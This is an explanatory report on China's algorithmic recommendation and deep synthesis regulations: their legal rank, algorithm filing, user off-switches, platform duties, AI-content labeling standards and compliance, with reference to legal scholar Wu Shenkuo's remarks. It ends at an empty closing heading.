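# Wu Shenkuo on China's Algorithm Recommendation and Deep Synthesis Regulations

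## Wu Shenkuo and the two regulations

Wu Shenkuo is a legal scholar at Beijing Normal University who works on internet law. Two Chinese regulations in that field cover particular uses of artificial intelligence. The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services (the Recommendation Provisions) have been in force since 1 March 2022 and cover the software that chooses what people see in apps such as WeChat, Douyin and Taobao. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) have been in force since 10 January 2023 and cover software that produces artificial text, images, sound and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the lead agency for both. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank,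 places the two at the start of China's rule-making on AI. A search of press coverage found no comment by Wu on either regulation, but it did not cover all of the Chinese-language press.

### Wu's position and public remarks

Beijing Normal University Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025), a news item from June 2025, lists Wu as an associate professor and doctoral supervisor at the law school. It mentions no role in an industry association or government body. The item reports on a forum about law and the internet in Hefei, where Wu gave a speech titled "China's Rule of Law Practice on Artificial Intelligence" on 10 June 2025. The speech is the only dated example of Wu's remarks on AI rules cited here, and it came more than two years after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect. In the law school's summary, Wu named neither regulation.

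Wu spoke instead about Chinese AI law as a whole. Wu said that good legal practice starts from a clear overall design based on stable values, which Wu took from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China issued in 2023. Wu called Chinese rule-making pragmatic and innovative, and cited the State Council's 2025 legislative plan, which included work on AI legislation, as a sign that a comprehensive national framework was now on the "fast track". At the end of the speech, Wu said that regulators should stay flexible, set minimum safety standards, and make the rules predictable enough for companies to keep innovating.

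Two bureaus of the CAC organised the forum with the university, so Wu was speaking as a guest of the regulator responsible for both sets of rules. Other speakers still raised complaints, according to the Beijing Normal University Law School. Ding Daoqin, who heads legal research at Douyin Group, said that copyright and privacy law left Chinese developers short of training data, and a professor from another university said that legislation on development lagged behind legislation on security. The one-paragraph summary of Wu's speech, written by Wu's employer, includes no such criticism but may have left some out.

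### Press commentary as evidence

Expert comment on a new Chinese regulation usually reaches the public as a sentence or two in a news report, within about a day of the rule's publication. The Recommendation Provisions came out on 4 January 2022. On the same day, *China's new regulations to improve algorithm recommendation services* (2022), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Liu Dingding, an independent analyst in Beijing, who expected the rules to protect small internet businesses from the giants. Sixth Tone's *China's New Algorithm Rules Take Aim at Big Tech Companies* carried a comment by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who highlighted a ban on using algorithms to spread fake news, a late addition to the text. The day after the Deep Synthesis Provisions came out in December, Pan Zhigeng, the dean of a school of artificial intelligence, told Global Times that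 fake faces and voices could now pass for real ones, and that the rules would serve as a warning to criminals.

Remarks like these record what an informed person expected before anyone had complied with the rules or broken them, so they are not evidence of the rules' effects. Reporters also choose which remarks to print, and their reports can misstate the law. The new rules allow platforms to base recommendations on personal preferences but require them to let users switch those recommendations off. TechNode's *Digital policy experts weigh in on China's new algorithm regulation* (2022) reported this correctly, but Global Times wrote in January 2022 that the rules banned the practice. TechNode, a technology news site, published its article five weeks after the rules took effect. It quoted both the Hong Kong law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who feared for the growth of companies such as ByteDance,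 and an unnamed industry insider who thought the rules would benefit the sector in the long run.

The CAC also publishes commentary. One essay, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has translated as *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, sets out the legal principles behind the Recommendation Provisions. An essay gives its author more space than a newspaper quotation does, but the CAC chose this one to explain its own rule, so it is unlikely to discuss the rule's faults at length.

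### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

A recommendation algorithm is a program that predicts which items a particular user will respond to and puts those first. A short-video app, for example, records which clips a person watches to the end, skips or shares. It compares this record with those of other users, estimates how likely the person is to watch each available clip, and shows the most likely ones. It then adds the person's reaction to the record and uses it in the next round of estimates.

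The legal category is wider than what most people would call a recommender. Article 2 of the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2022), defines the technology by listing types of algorithm, starting with those that generate or synthesise content and then those that push personalised content to users. Sixth Tone also mentions sorting, selecting and filtering. The rules protect gig workers whose shifts and orders an algorithm schedules, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so they also cover a program that assigns meals to delivery riders. Because the list includes generation, the Recommendation Provisions already applied to synthetic content before the CAC issued a separate rule for it.

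The regulations followed public complaints that Chinese platforms used algorithms to hold users' attention, manipulate prices and squeeze gig workers. In October 2021 the market regulator fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.44 billion yuan, about $530 million, for monopolistic practices, and told it to correct its commission charges and algorithm rules.

A deepfake is a fake picture, video or recording made with deep learning, in which a computer program learns patterns from many examples. Such a program can put a person's face on someone else's body if it has enough footage of the face, or imitate a voice if it has enough recorded speech. "Deep synthesis" is a broader term, although Global Times uses the two interchangeably. It is the regulation's term for the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Sixth Tone's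 *China Passes Landmark Regulation Targeting 'Deepfakes'* lists automatic text generation, text-to-speech and virtual figures among the things it covers. A program that writes product descriptions therefore counts as deep synthesis, whether or not it deceives anyone.

Deception had nevertheless caused the alarm. In 2019 the app Zao, which put users' faces into scenes from well-known films and television series, drew heavy criticism for collecting photographs and other user data. Global Times, citing the news agency Xinhua, reported that a person surnamed Chen in the city of Wenzhou lost nearly 50,000 yuan to criminals who had generated the face of a friend of Chen's. The paper also describes a lawsuit in Hangzhou over an app developer who had used a woman's costume videos as templates and charged customers between 68 and 198 yuan to put themselves into them. The city's internet court ordered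 the developer to apologise and pay the woman 5,000 yuan. The Deep Synthesis Provisions were not yet in force at the time, so existing law could already reach at least some deepfakes. In the Hangzhou case it gave one victim a remedy after the event, while the new rules gave companies duties to carry out in advance, including labeling synthetic content.

### Issuing bodies and timeline

The CAC issued both regulations jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which had fined Meituan, joined them for the Recommendation Provisions only. Its involvement fits the content of those rules, which include clauses on unfair competition and price discrimination. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), from a Stanford project that translates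 Chinese technology policy, Graham Webster points out that the draft had named only the CAC as the administering authority and that the final version added the others.

The adoption and signature dates below come from the official texts, the second of which is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). The dates of the drafts come from DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) and Inside Privacy's *China Takes the Lead on Regulating Novel Technologies* (2022).

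| Step | Recommendation Provisions | Deep Synthesis Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| CAC releases draft for comment | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Comment period ends | 26 September 2021 | 28 February 2022 |
| CAC adopts final text | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 |
| Heads of issuing bodies sign | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| CAC publishes final text | 4 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 |
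| Rules take effect | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |

Some reports date the same events differently. TechNode says the Recommendation Provisions were "announced last November", which matches when the CAC adopted the text internally, not when it published it. Carnegie refers to the "2021 rules", dating them from the draft.

The two projects overlapped. The CAC released its deep synthesis draft 24 days after publishing the final recommendation rules, before those rules took effect. The first regulation was adopted seven weeks after public comment ended, and the second eight months after. Companies then had eight weeks to prepare for the Recommendation Provisions and thirty days to prepare for the Deep Synthesis Provisions, although they had been able to read the deep synthesis draft for most of a year.

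### The rank of a departmental rule

English-language reports call both texts "regulations", which obscures their rank in Chinese law. Laws are the highest form of ordinary legislation, and only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and bodies of similar standing issue departmental rules, which rank lower still. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classifies the Recommendation Provisions as departmental rules. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, also a joint order, are in the same class.

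Both regulations rank below laws and administrative regulations, as their opening articles show. Article 1 of each lists the higher legislation it is based on: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, and a set of State Council measures on internet information services. Under Article 2 of each, a law or administrative regulation prevails where it provides otherwise. The CAC could therefore specify how existing law applied to a recommender system or a face-swapping app, but could not override that law.

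A rule's rank also affects its penalties. Under the penalty article of the Recommendation Provisions, in the English version by Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the authorities first apply any sanctions in higher laws. The rule's own penalties apply only where those laws contain none. They start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. If the company does not comply, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Meituan's antitrust fine was more than thirty thousand times that maximum. For a large platform, the financial threat comes almost entirely from the higher laws, although a suspension under the rule could hurt far more than the rule's fine.

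In 2025, Wu described national AI legislation as moving ahead. If the legislature passed it as a law, it would rank above both regulations and prevail wherever they conflicted with it.

### Primary responsibility

Both regulations rest on a principle that Chinese officials call 主体责任, usually translated as "primary responsibility". It means that the company running a service is the first party accountable for the service's security and content. When something goes wrong, the regulator can ask the company whether the required safeguards were in place, without first pursuing the user who posted the material.

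Article 7 of each regulation states the principle in slightly different words. The Recommendation Provisions, as published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, require providers to fulfil their primary responsibility for the security of algorithms. The *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, the Chinese text of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, refers instead to primary responsibility for the security of information. Each article then lists the systems a company must build to meet that responsibility. The two lists have much in common, including user registration and a review of how the algorithm works.

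Article 7 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires the operator of a face-swapping app to register its users and set up a way of checking what they publish. If a user makes a false video of a neighbour and the operator has not done these things, the operator is itself in breach, whatever happens to the user. The Recommendation Provisions work the same way, and their penalty article lists their own Article 7 among the provisions whose violation can be sanctioned. A company can therefore be penalised for lacking the required systems, without proof that it intended harm.

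Providers bear primary responsibility, but others also have duties. Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions forbids every organisation and individual to use the technology for illegal purposes, and it bars both users and providers from making or spreading fake news. Primary responsibility is a duty towards the state, and the regulator decides when to enforce it. Article 7 does not itself determine what a company owes to an injured person. The woman in the Hangzhou case won her 5,000 yuan through a private claim over the use of her likeness. Some providers must also give the regulator information about their algorithms before any complaint arises, through a procedure known as algorithm filing.

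## Algorithm filing and platform duties under the 2022 rules

Only some companies have to file their algorithms with the regulator, but most of the other duties in the Recommendation Provisions apply to every provider of a covered service, from search engines to delivery platforms. The search found no comment by Wu on either regulation, or on filing, user choice or platform responsibility in general.

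### Five kinds of algorithm

Article 2 covers five kinds of algorithm when companies use them to provide information to users online. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) lists them in translation as generation or synthesis, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated article in which a Chinese IT professional explained the rules as they took effect, gives examples of three. The question-and-answer site Zhihu uses personalised recommendation to push posts to readers, Baidu uses search filtering to produce its results, and Taobao uses ranking to order goods. A program that assigns orders to delivery riders is a dispatching algorithm.

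### The off switch

Article 17 requires companies to offer users either a version of the service that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the company must stop using it immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that the app uses to target them. A tag is a label such as "fad follower", which a company might infer from a person's phone model and shopping list. Article 16 requires companies to tell users clearly that the service uses an algorithm and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms.

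The large platforms complied quickly, at least in form. By mid-March 2022 Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all had an off option, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). But most operators had put it deep in their privacy and advertising settings, as Li (2022) complained in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, published in the state-run China Daily. The IT professional whom CSIS translated had trouble finding the option in several major apps and suggested reversing the default, so that companies would need users' express permission to personalise anything. Under the present rule, users who never find the option keep receiving personalised recommendations. Article 17 requires the option to be "convenient" but sets no test of convenience, such as a maximum number of taps.

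### Prices and working conditions

Article 21 forbids companies from using a consumer's preferences and buying habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. The Chinese name for this practice, 大数据杀熟, means roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". For example, a hotel-booking site might detect that a regular customer never compares prices and show them a higher rate than a newcomer for the same room.

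The word "unreasonable" in Article 21 matters because some price differences do not harm buyers. Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, presents the economists' argument that charging people different prices can widen a market and raise total welfare. Wang, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, replies that the seller knows far more than the buyer and uses that knowledge to take the buyer's share of the gain. Article 21 does not define which differences are reasonable.

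Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) point out in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* that consumers who sue over such pricing very rarely win, although several laws now contain clauses against it. One difficulty is proof, since each customer sees only one price. A guesthouse owner whom Wang cites usually compares prices on two phones when booking a room. Wen and Zhu also describe a newer variant from the annual Singles' Day sales, in which platforms kept regular customers out of promotions. In January 2026 the market regulator opened an investigation of the travel site Ctrip under the Anti-Monopoly Law, not the Recommendation Provisions. The investigation was mainly over interference in the prices of hotels and other merchants, but partly over price discrimination against customers.

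The protections for gig workers are just as general. Under Article 20, a platform that dispatches work must protect its workers' pay, rest and holidays, and must set up and improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate pay and rewards, and set working time. The article sets no minimum delivery time or maximum working day. A rider whose app allows twenty minutes for a thirty-minute trip can therefore cite a general right to rest, but no specific limit that the platform has broken.

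Delivery riders' treatment was still a public issue in September 2026, when the market regulator promised closer supervision of platforms' data, algorithms and traffic. The state broadcaster CCTV, in *算法要透明，平台要尽责* (2026), cited the riders' situation as an example of what had gone wrong. The same regulator had issued antitrust compliance guidelines in February, which encourage platforms to combine technical checks with human review, withdraw and adjust an algorithm when they find a risk, and keep audit records, but these recommendations give riders no new rights.

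### Mainstream values

Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", which the regulation does not define, and to spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting and politically acceptable content. Article 11 requires such content to appear on front pages, hot-search lists, selected topics, pop-up windows and other prominent places. It also requires a mechanism for staff to override the algorithm manually.

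Article 14 forbids companies from using algorithms to hide information, recommend it excessively or control hot-search lists in order to influence public opinion. Companies must therefore keep their own interests out of the hot-search list while promoting the values the state prefers, so a ranking that simply reflects what people search for would not satisfy the rules. The ban fits the account in South China Morning Post's *China’s algorithm law takes effect*, which presented the regulation as an effort to curb large technology companies' influence over online opinion.

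### Fines and campaigns

The regulation's own fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan applies to breaches of only some of these duties. For the rest, Article 32 refers regulators to other applicable laws and rules.

| Duty | Article | Covered by the regulation's own fine |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid algorithms that lead users to addiction or overspending | 8 | Yes |
| Explain the algorithm to users | 16 | Yes |
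| Offer an off switch and control over tags | 17 | Yes |
| File the algorithm | 24 | Yes |
| Promote mainstream values | 6 and 11 | No |
| Protect workers' pay and rest | 20 | No |
| Avoid unreasonable price differences | 21 | No |

Regulators have also pressured companies through campaigns. From 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025, the four agencies behind the Recommendation Provisions campaigned against repetitive feeds, manipulated rankings, price discrimination and harm to gig workers, among other problems. Companies had to check themselves against an official list and correct any problems they found, according to *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* by Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao. The campaign targeted price discrimination and the treatment of workers even though the regulation itself sets no fine for either.

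Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili changed features to give users more choice and more varied content, according to the CAC's account in Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*. But a CAC official conceded that some of the features did not work well and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. This admission is more credible than the list of improvements because the regulator had reason to present its campaign as a success.

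A dispute in October 2026 raised the question of how much responsibility platforms bear for what they recommend. The actor Wu Yue complained that a video account had used AI to clone the actor's face and voice to sell goods. The platform closed the account, but Yi Qijiang (2026) argued in the National Business Daily article *算法推荐了假“吴越”，技术中立不是平台挡箭牌* that this was not enough. Yi reasoned that platforms cannot plead that their technology is neutral, because they push such videos to a celebrity's fans and earn commission on the sales. Yi wanted platforms to confirm the celebrity's permission before publishing such videos.

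This goes beyond the text of the Recommendation Provisions. Under Article 9, a platform that discovers an unlabeled synthetic video must label it before letting it spread further, and must stop transmitting any illegal material it discovers. Article 7 requires platforms to have a system for reviewing what users publish, as part of their primary responsibility. Neither article mentions checking whether the person shown has agreed.

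### How a short-video app files

An app that chooses short videos for each viewer uses a personalised recommender, so the regulation applies to it. It must also file its algorithm if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", which roughly means people can use it to voice opinions or get others to act. The essay published by the CAC and translated by CSIS justifies this extra duty by citing the risk such services pose to national security.

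The Recommendation Provisions do not define the test, so companies have to use a definition from separate CAC rules on security assessments. Liu Tianlong (2025) quotes it in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a university social-science journal article on the filing system. The definition names forums, blogs, chat groups, livestreaming and short video, among others, and any other service that offers the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people for a particular activity. The app must file because short video is on the list. A recipe app that lets users post short clips would also have to file, because the definition covers services that merely include one of the named functions. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of Guantao, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, advise companies to assume that any information service for the public may be covered.

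The app must submit its details through the online filing system within ten working days of starting its service. Article 24 requires the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text that the company intends to publish. For the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Du (2022) studied screenshots from the registry's user manual in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. They found that the forms also require a company to name every dataset used to train its model, give the source of each, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The company must also upload its security self-assessment as a PDF. The app would therefore have to disclose the viewing records used to train its recommender, but apparently not its code, since Sheehan and Du concluded that filing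 does not give the government direct access to it.

After a provider files, the CAC or its provincial office has thirty working days to respond. Article 25 requires it to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry if the materials are complete, and to refuse and explain why if they are not. The article does not require officials to judge at this stage whether the recommendations are fair or safe, although Article 28 lets regulators assess an algorithm's security separately and order corrections. Because providers have ten working days from launch to file, the filing rules allow an app to operate for up to forty working days, about eight weeks, before its provider receives an answer.

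Once the app has its filing number, it must display the number prominently with a link to the public entry. It must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. If it never files and ignores an order to do so, regulators can fine it and suspend its updates, which for a short-video service could mean no new videos. A company that obtains its filing with false materials can lose it under Article 33 and, in serious cases, pay a fine in the same range.

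### What the registry shows

The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Each public entry was usually a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du found almost no meaningful detail in them. Weibo's entry for its hot-search list, for instance, amounts to this formula:

hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

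Without knowing how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or sets the coefficient, nobody can use its formula to check whether the company has moved a topic up or down. The regulator does not publish the dataset names or the self-assessment.

Sheehan and Du also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received. They cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to officials. They still saw a use for the registry, because officials who know which algorithms exist can work out what to ask for next. They compared the registry with China's early internet controls, which outsiders often called futile before the government gradually tightened them.

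The registry has grown well beyond the first batch. Liu reports that 940 deep synthesis algorithms had completed filing by April 2024. The Deep Synthesis Provisions had extended the filing duty to deep synthesis providers. The registry is almost certainly larger now than this count, which is more than two years old and leaves out recommendation algorithms.

### Disputes over filing

Chinese legal scholars disagree about the legal effect of filing, and Liu identifies four views. Some scholars treat filing as a licence that an algorithm needs to enter the market. Others see it as official confirmation to users that the state recognises the algorithm. A third group regards it as mere notification, so a company remains fully liable for any harm its algorithm later causes. Liu prefers the fourth view, that filing is a factual act of record-keeping with no direct effect on anyone's rights.

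The text gives little support to the view that filing is a licence. Article 24 allows a service to start before it files, and Article 25 requires officials to accept complete materials. Liu also argues that the review is only formal and that a licence would put a barrier in the way of new technology. Later in the same article, however, Liu proposes measures that would create much the same barrier: strict review and firm approval before launch, and permits for some uses of generative AI, such as film-making.

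Liu also argues that the scope of filing is unclear. The five kinds of algorithm are used in apps with very different levels of influence, the filing test depends on a definition borrowed from other rules, and providers of low-risk services fill in much the same form as providers of high-risk ones. Liu wants regulators to weigh an algorithm's risk, its connection to the public interest, how well people can explain it, and the company's record of compliance. This would spare some harmless services the paperwork, but it would give officials four matters of judgement to argue over instead of one. In the 2025 speech, Wu called for AI rules that companies can predict, but did not mention filing. A broad test that covers nearly every public service may be easier to predict than a finely graded one, though it makes more companies spend time and money on filing.

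The sparse public entries are harder to defend. Liu objects that companies largely decide what to publish, and proposes a list of protected secrets, with more disclosure from riskier services. Companies do have trade secrets to protect, and Article 29 requires officials to keep any they learn confidential. But Article 16 has required every provider to publish its algorithms' basic principles, purposes and mechanisms since March 2022. In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish this same information, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025), which suggests that their existing disclosures were inadequate.

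Defenders of the registry reply that public disclosure is only part of its purpose. The CAC essay calls filing a form of "flexible governance" that collects information for the state, informs the public and encourages companies to govern themselves. It also concedes that the system needs more detailed rules. Pi, Singh and Li (2026), writing from outside the Chinese government, reach a related conclusion in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*. They compared the Chinese registry with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. They conclude that, depending on its design, a register can also serve as approval before a product reaches the market, a way to understand a whole industry, or a base for further regulation. They therefore advise against judging registers mainly by their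 transparency.

This is a fair defence of the registry as a tool for officials, who receive much more information than they publish. The registry is less useful to a customer who suspects an unfair price or a rider who wants to know how an app sets delivery times, because they can see only the public entry.

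## Labeling synthetic content under the 2023 rules

The Deep Synthesis Provisions rely partly on visible or audible notices on synthetic content. They also impose duties on the companies and users who handle that content before it reaches an audience. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies specified the labeling duties more precisely in the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labeling Measures). These took effect on 1 September 2025, together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that sets details such as lettering size.

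### Wu on AI impersonation

A limited press search found one comment by Wu on deepfakes, from June 2026, more than three years after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect, and none on the Labeling Measures. Chen Dandan's Workers' Daily report *权威“名医”竟为AI“克隆”，带货套路令人防不胜防* (2026) describes a video in which an expert appeared to recommend a brand of tablet sweets. Market regulators in Guangdong province found that AI had produced both the picture and the voice, and they penalised the company responsible. Chen asked Wu about such cases, introducing Wu as deputy director of the research centre of the Internet Society of China, an industry association.

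Wu said that using AI to imitate celebrities in sales videos could infringe their rights to their likeness and voice. If the product was poor, buyers might also blame the celebrity, whose reputation would suffer. The seller could face administrative penalties for false advertising and, in serious cases, prosecution for fraud. These acts are wrongs under general law, whether or not the seller uses AI.

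Wu wanted regulators to enforce the mandatory labeling of AI content, detect fakes more accurately and coordinate across departments. Wu also thought platforms should review content more strictly and respond faster to violations. The quoted remarks do not name the Deep Synthesis Provisions. By June 2026, the 2025 Measures and newer rules for livestream sales also required labeling, so the remarks don't show what Wu thought of labels in 2023.

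### Who owes what

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) divide duties among several parties. A provider offers a deep synthesis service, such as a face-swapping app. A technical supporter supplies the underlying technology, for example by licensing a face-swapping model to the app's owner. Users make, copy, publish or spread content with the service. App stores have a separate duty to check the apps they distribute.

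| Party | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Verify users' identities, review what they submit and what the tool produces, mark and label output, correct false information, handle complaints | 9–12, 16, 17 |
| Provider and technical supporter | Protect training data, prompt users to obtain consent for editing a face or voice, assess security, file algorithms | 14, 15, 19 |
| User | Avoid making or spreading fake news, obtain consent from the person shown, leave labels in place | 6, 14, 18 |
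| App store | Check an app's security assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules | 13 |

Some duties reach further than the table suggests. The ban on fake news also binds providers, and the ban on removing labels binds everyone.

Providers must mark content in two ways. Article 16 requires a technical mark on everything users make with the service, and the mark must not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the service could confuse or mislead the public. It lists services that write like a person, imitate voices, generate or swap faces, or create realistic immersive scenes, along with any other service that generates or significantly alters content. This last category is so broad that whether a label is necessary depends largely on the risk of confusion. A realistic video of a newsreader would need one, while an obvious cartoon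 might not. Where there is no such risk, Article 17 only requires the provider to offer a labeling function and tell users about it.

Under Article 14 of the official text from the Cyberspace Administration of China, an app must prompt users who edit someone's face or voice to inform that person and obtain their separate consent. The article does not require the app to check that the user has done so. This makes the rule weaker than Sixth Tone's description of it as a duty on companies to obtain consent from their users.

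Unlike the Recommendation Provisions, the Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fine of their own. Article 22 refers regulators to other laws and administrative regulations, and calls for heavier penalties where a violation has serious consequences. The Labeling Measures have a similar penalty clause.

### A face-swapped video, from app to platform

Suppose someone uses a phone app to put a famous actor's face on a video of a person selling skin cream, then posts the result on a short-video platform.

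Before anyone uses the app, its provider and technical supporter must assess the tool's security, themselves or through a professional body, because it edits faces. Both may also have to file with the CAC's algorithm registry. The app store must check the assessment and the filing. Since September 2025, Article 7 of the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) has also required the store to ask whether the app offers generative AI and, if so, to check its labeling materials.

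When the user signs up, the app must verify the user's identity, such as by mobile phone or identity card number. It may not offer publishing services to anyone it has not verified. When the user uploads the actor's picture, the app must give the prompt about consent. It must also review both the uploaded material and the finished video, using software or human reviewers. If it finds illegal or harmful content, it must act on it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. It must also penalize the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

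The app then has to add the technical mark and, because a fake endorsement could mislead people, the visible label. The 2023 rules required only a conspicuous label in a "reasonable" position. The new standard, which the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed, is far more specific. A video's label must appear at an edge or corner of the opening picture and stay there for at least two seconds at normal speed, whatever the video's length. It must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and say that the content is generated or synthesised. The height of the characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide.

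The standard also gives the hidden mark a common format. The app must write a field containing the term "AIGC" (AI-generated content) into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file. With invented names and numbers, the field could look like this once the video has reached a platform:

```
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "ExampleApp",
  "ProduceID": "000123",
  "ReservedCode1": "",
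  "ContentPropagator": "ExampleVideo",
  "PropagateID": "987654",
  "ReservedCode2": ""
}}
```

A label value of 1 means the content is synthetic, 2 means it may be, and 3 means someone suspects it is. The next entries identify the app and the video, and later ones identify the platform and its number for the video. The two reserved entries can hold a digital signature or other data that helps reveal tampering, but companies do not have to use them for this. The standard also does not require a digital watermark, a signal embedded in the picture or sound, although the Labeling Measures encourage one.

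If the user downloads the video, the file must normally carry the visible label. Under an exception in Article 9 of the Labeling Measures, the app may supply a copy without the label if the user requests one. The app must first make clear in its service agreement that the user is then responsible for labeling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception does not cover the hidden mark.

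The user must declare that the video is synthetic when posting it and apply the platform's label. The platform must also check the file. If the metadata identifies the video as synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it is. If the metadata contains no mark but the user has declared the video, the platform tells viewers that it may be synthetic. With neither a mark nor a declaration, if the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the video is synthetic. In all three cases the platform adds its own details to the metadata.

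The requirement that platforms check uploaded files for a mark was one of the main changes in 2025. Most duties in the Deep Synthesis Provisions had fallen on the app used to make a video, because a platform that only shows videos made elsewhere does not provide a synthesis tool. The Recommendation Provisions already required platforms to label synthetic content they discovered, but not to inspect each file for a mark.

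The 2023 ban on deleting, altering or hiding labels by technical means still applies to the user and to anyone who later copies the video. The Labeling Measures add bans on maliciously forging labels and on supplying tools or services to maliciously remove them. Neither the app nor the platform has to confirm at any step that the actor agreed, even with these additions.

### Compliance since 2023

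In May 2023, four months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect, Douyin told creators to label AI-generated content prominently and held them responsible for its consequences, regardless of how they made it. Creators who used virtual characters had to register them and verify their own identities. Douyin asked more of creators than the regulation, which placed the labeling duty on companies that offered the tools. In 2025, the Labeling Measures required users of all content platforms to declare AI-generated content in a similar way.

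On 1 September 2025, Douyin, Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Weibo introduced AI labeling functions, according to Lin Ke's *AI痕迹追踪简史*, a history of methods for tracing machine-made content. In one early outside test, Kuaishou performed reasonably well in its first week, while Douyin's automatic detection hardly worked. By late October, another outlet found that Douyin recognized the most AI videos, and that Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video service labeled none of the AI videos that lacked a watermark. The reversal may reflect different test videos as much as improvements in the software. Lin explains that the platforms relied mainly on existing watermarks and creators' declarations, and detected AI content much less accurately without them.

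The CAC responded in 2026 by requiring creators to select one of six content labels, including one for AI-generated material, before posting a short video, as Chen reported. The large short-video platforms had this in place from 14 June, according to CNFOL's *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026). The requirement prevents creators from forgetting the label, but a dishonest creator can still pick the wrong one.

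CCTV reported in *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026) that the great majority of AI videos carried a label by October 2026, but it gave no figure and did not explain how it reached this conclusion. Any such estimate is likely to be too high, because observers are least likely to recognize the best unlabeled fakes as AI. CCTV also noted that some creators still evaded the labels and that platforms missed some videos.

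Written text has proved harder to label than video. In *唐家三少呼吁加强AI网文治理，想落地却不易*, a report on AI-written web novels, Lü Qian (2026) points out that a reader can copy a passage without the notice at the end, and that pasting it elsewhere removes the metadata. The platform then has to judge from the writing alone. Detection software is a poor substitute for a label. One program rated a novel that its author had published online in 2016 as 90% AI-generated, and another rated a classic essay by Zhu Ziqing, who died in 1948, at nearly 63%.

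These errors can harm innocent writers. The Beijing Internet Court's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026) describes a case that a user surnamed Tang brought against a platform. The platform had decided that Tang's answer to a question was unlabeled AI text, hidden it and barred Tang from posting for a day. It said that both software and human reviewers had identified the text as AI-generated, but refused to explain how, citing technical secrets. The court accepted that the platform's contract allowed it to check for AI content, but said it needed a reasonable basis for its finding. The court also thought it unrealistic to ask for drafts of an answer written on the spot. Because the platform controlled the software and had not explained its finding, the court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

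The judgment gives users some protection against the push for better detection, which Wu also supported. Platforms may fail in their duties to the regulator if they label too little, but they may now lose in court if they punish users based on an unexplained score.

### Labels on fraudulent videos

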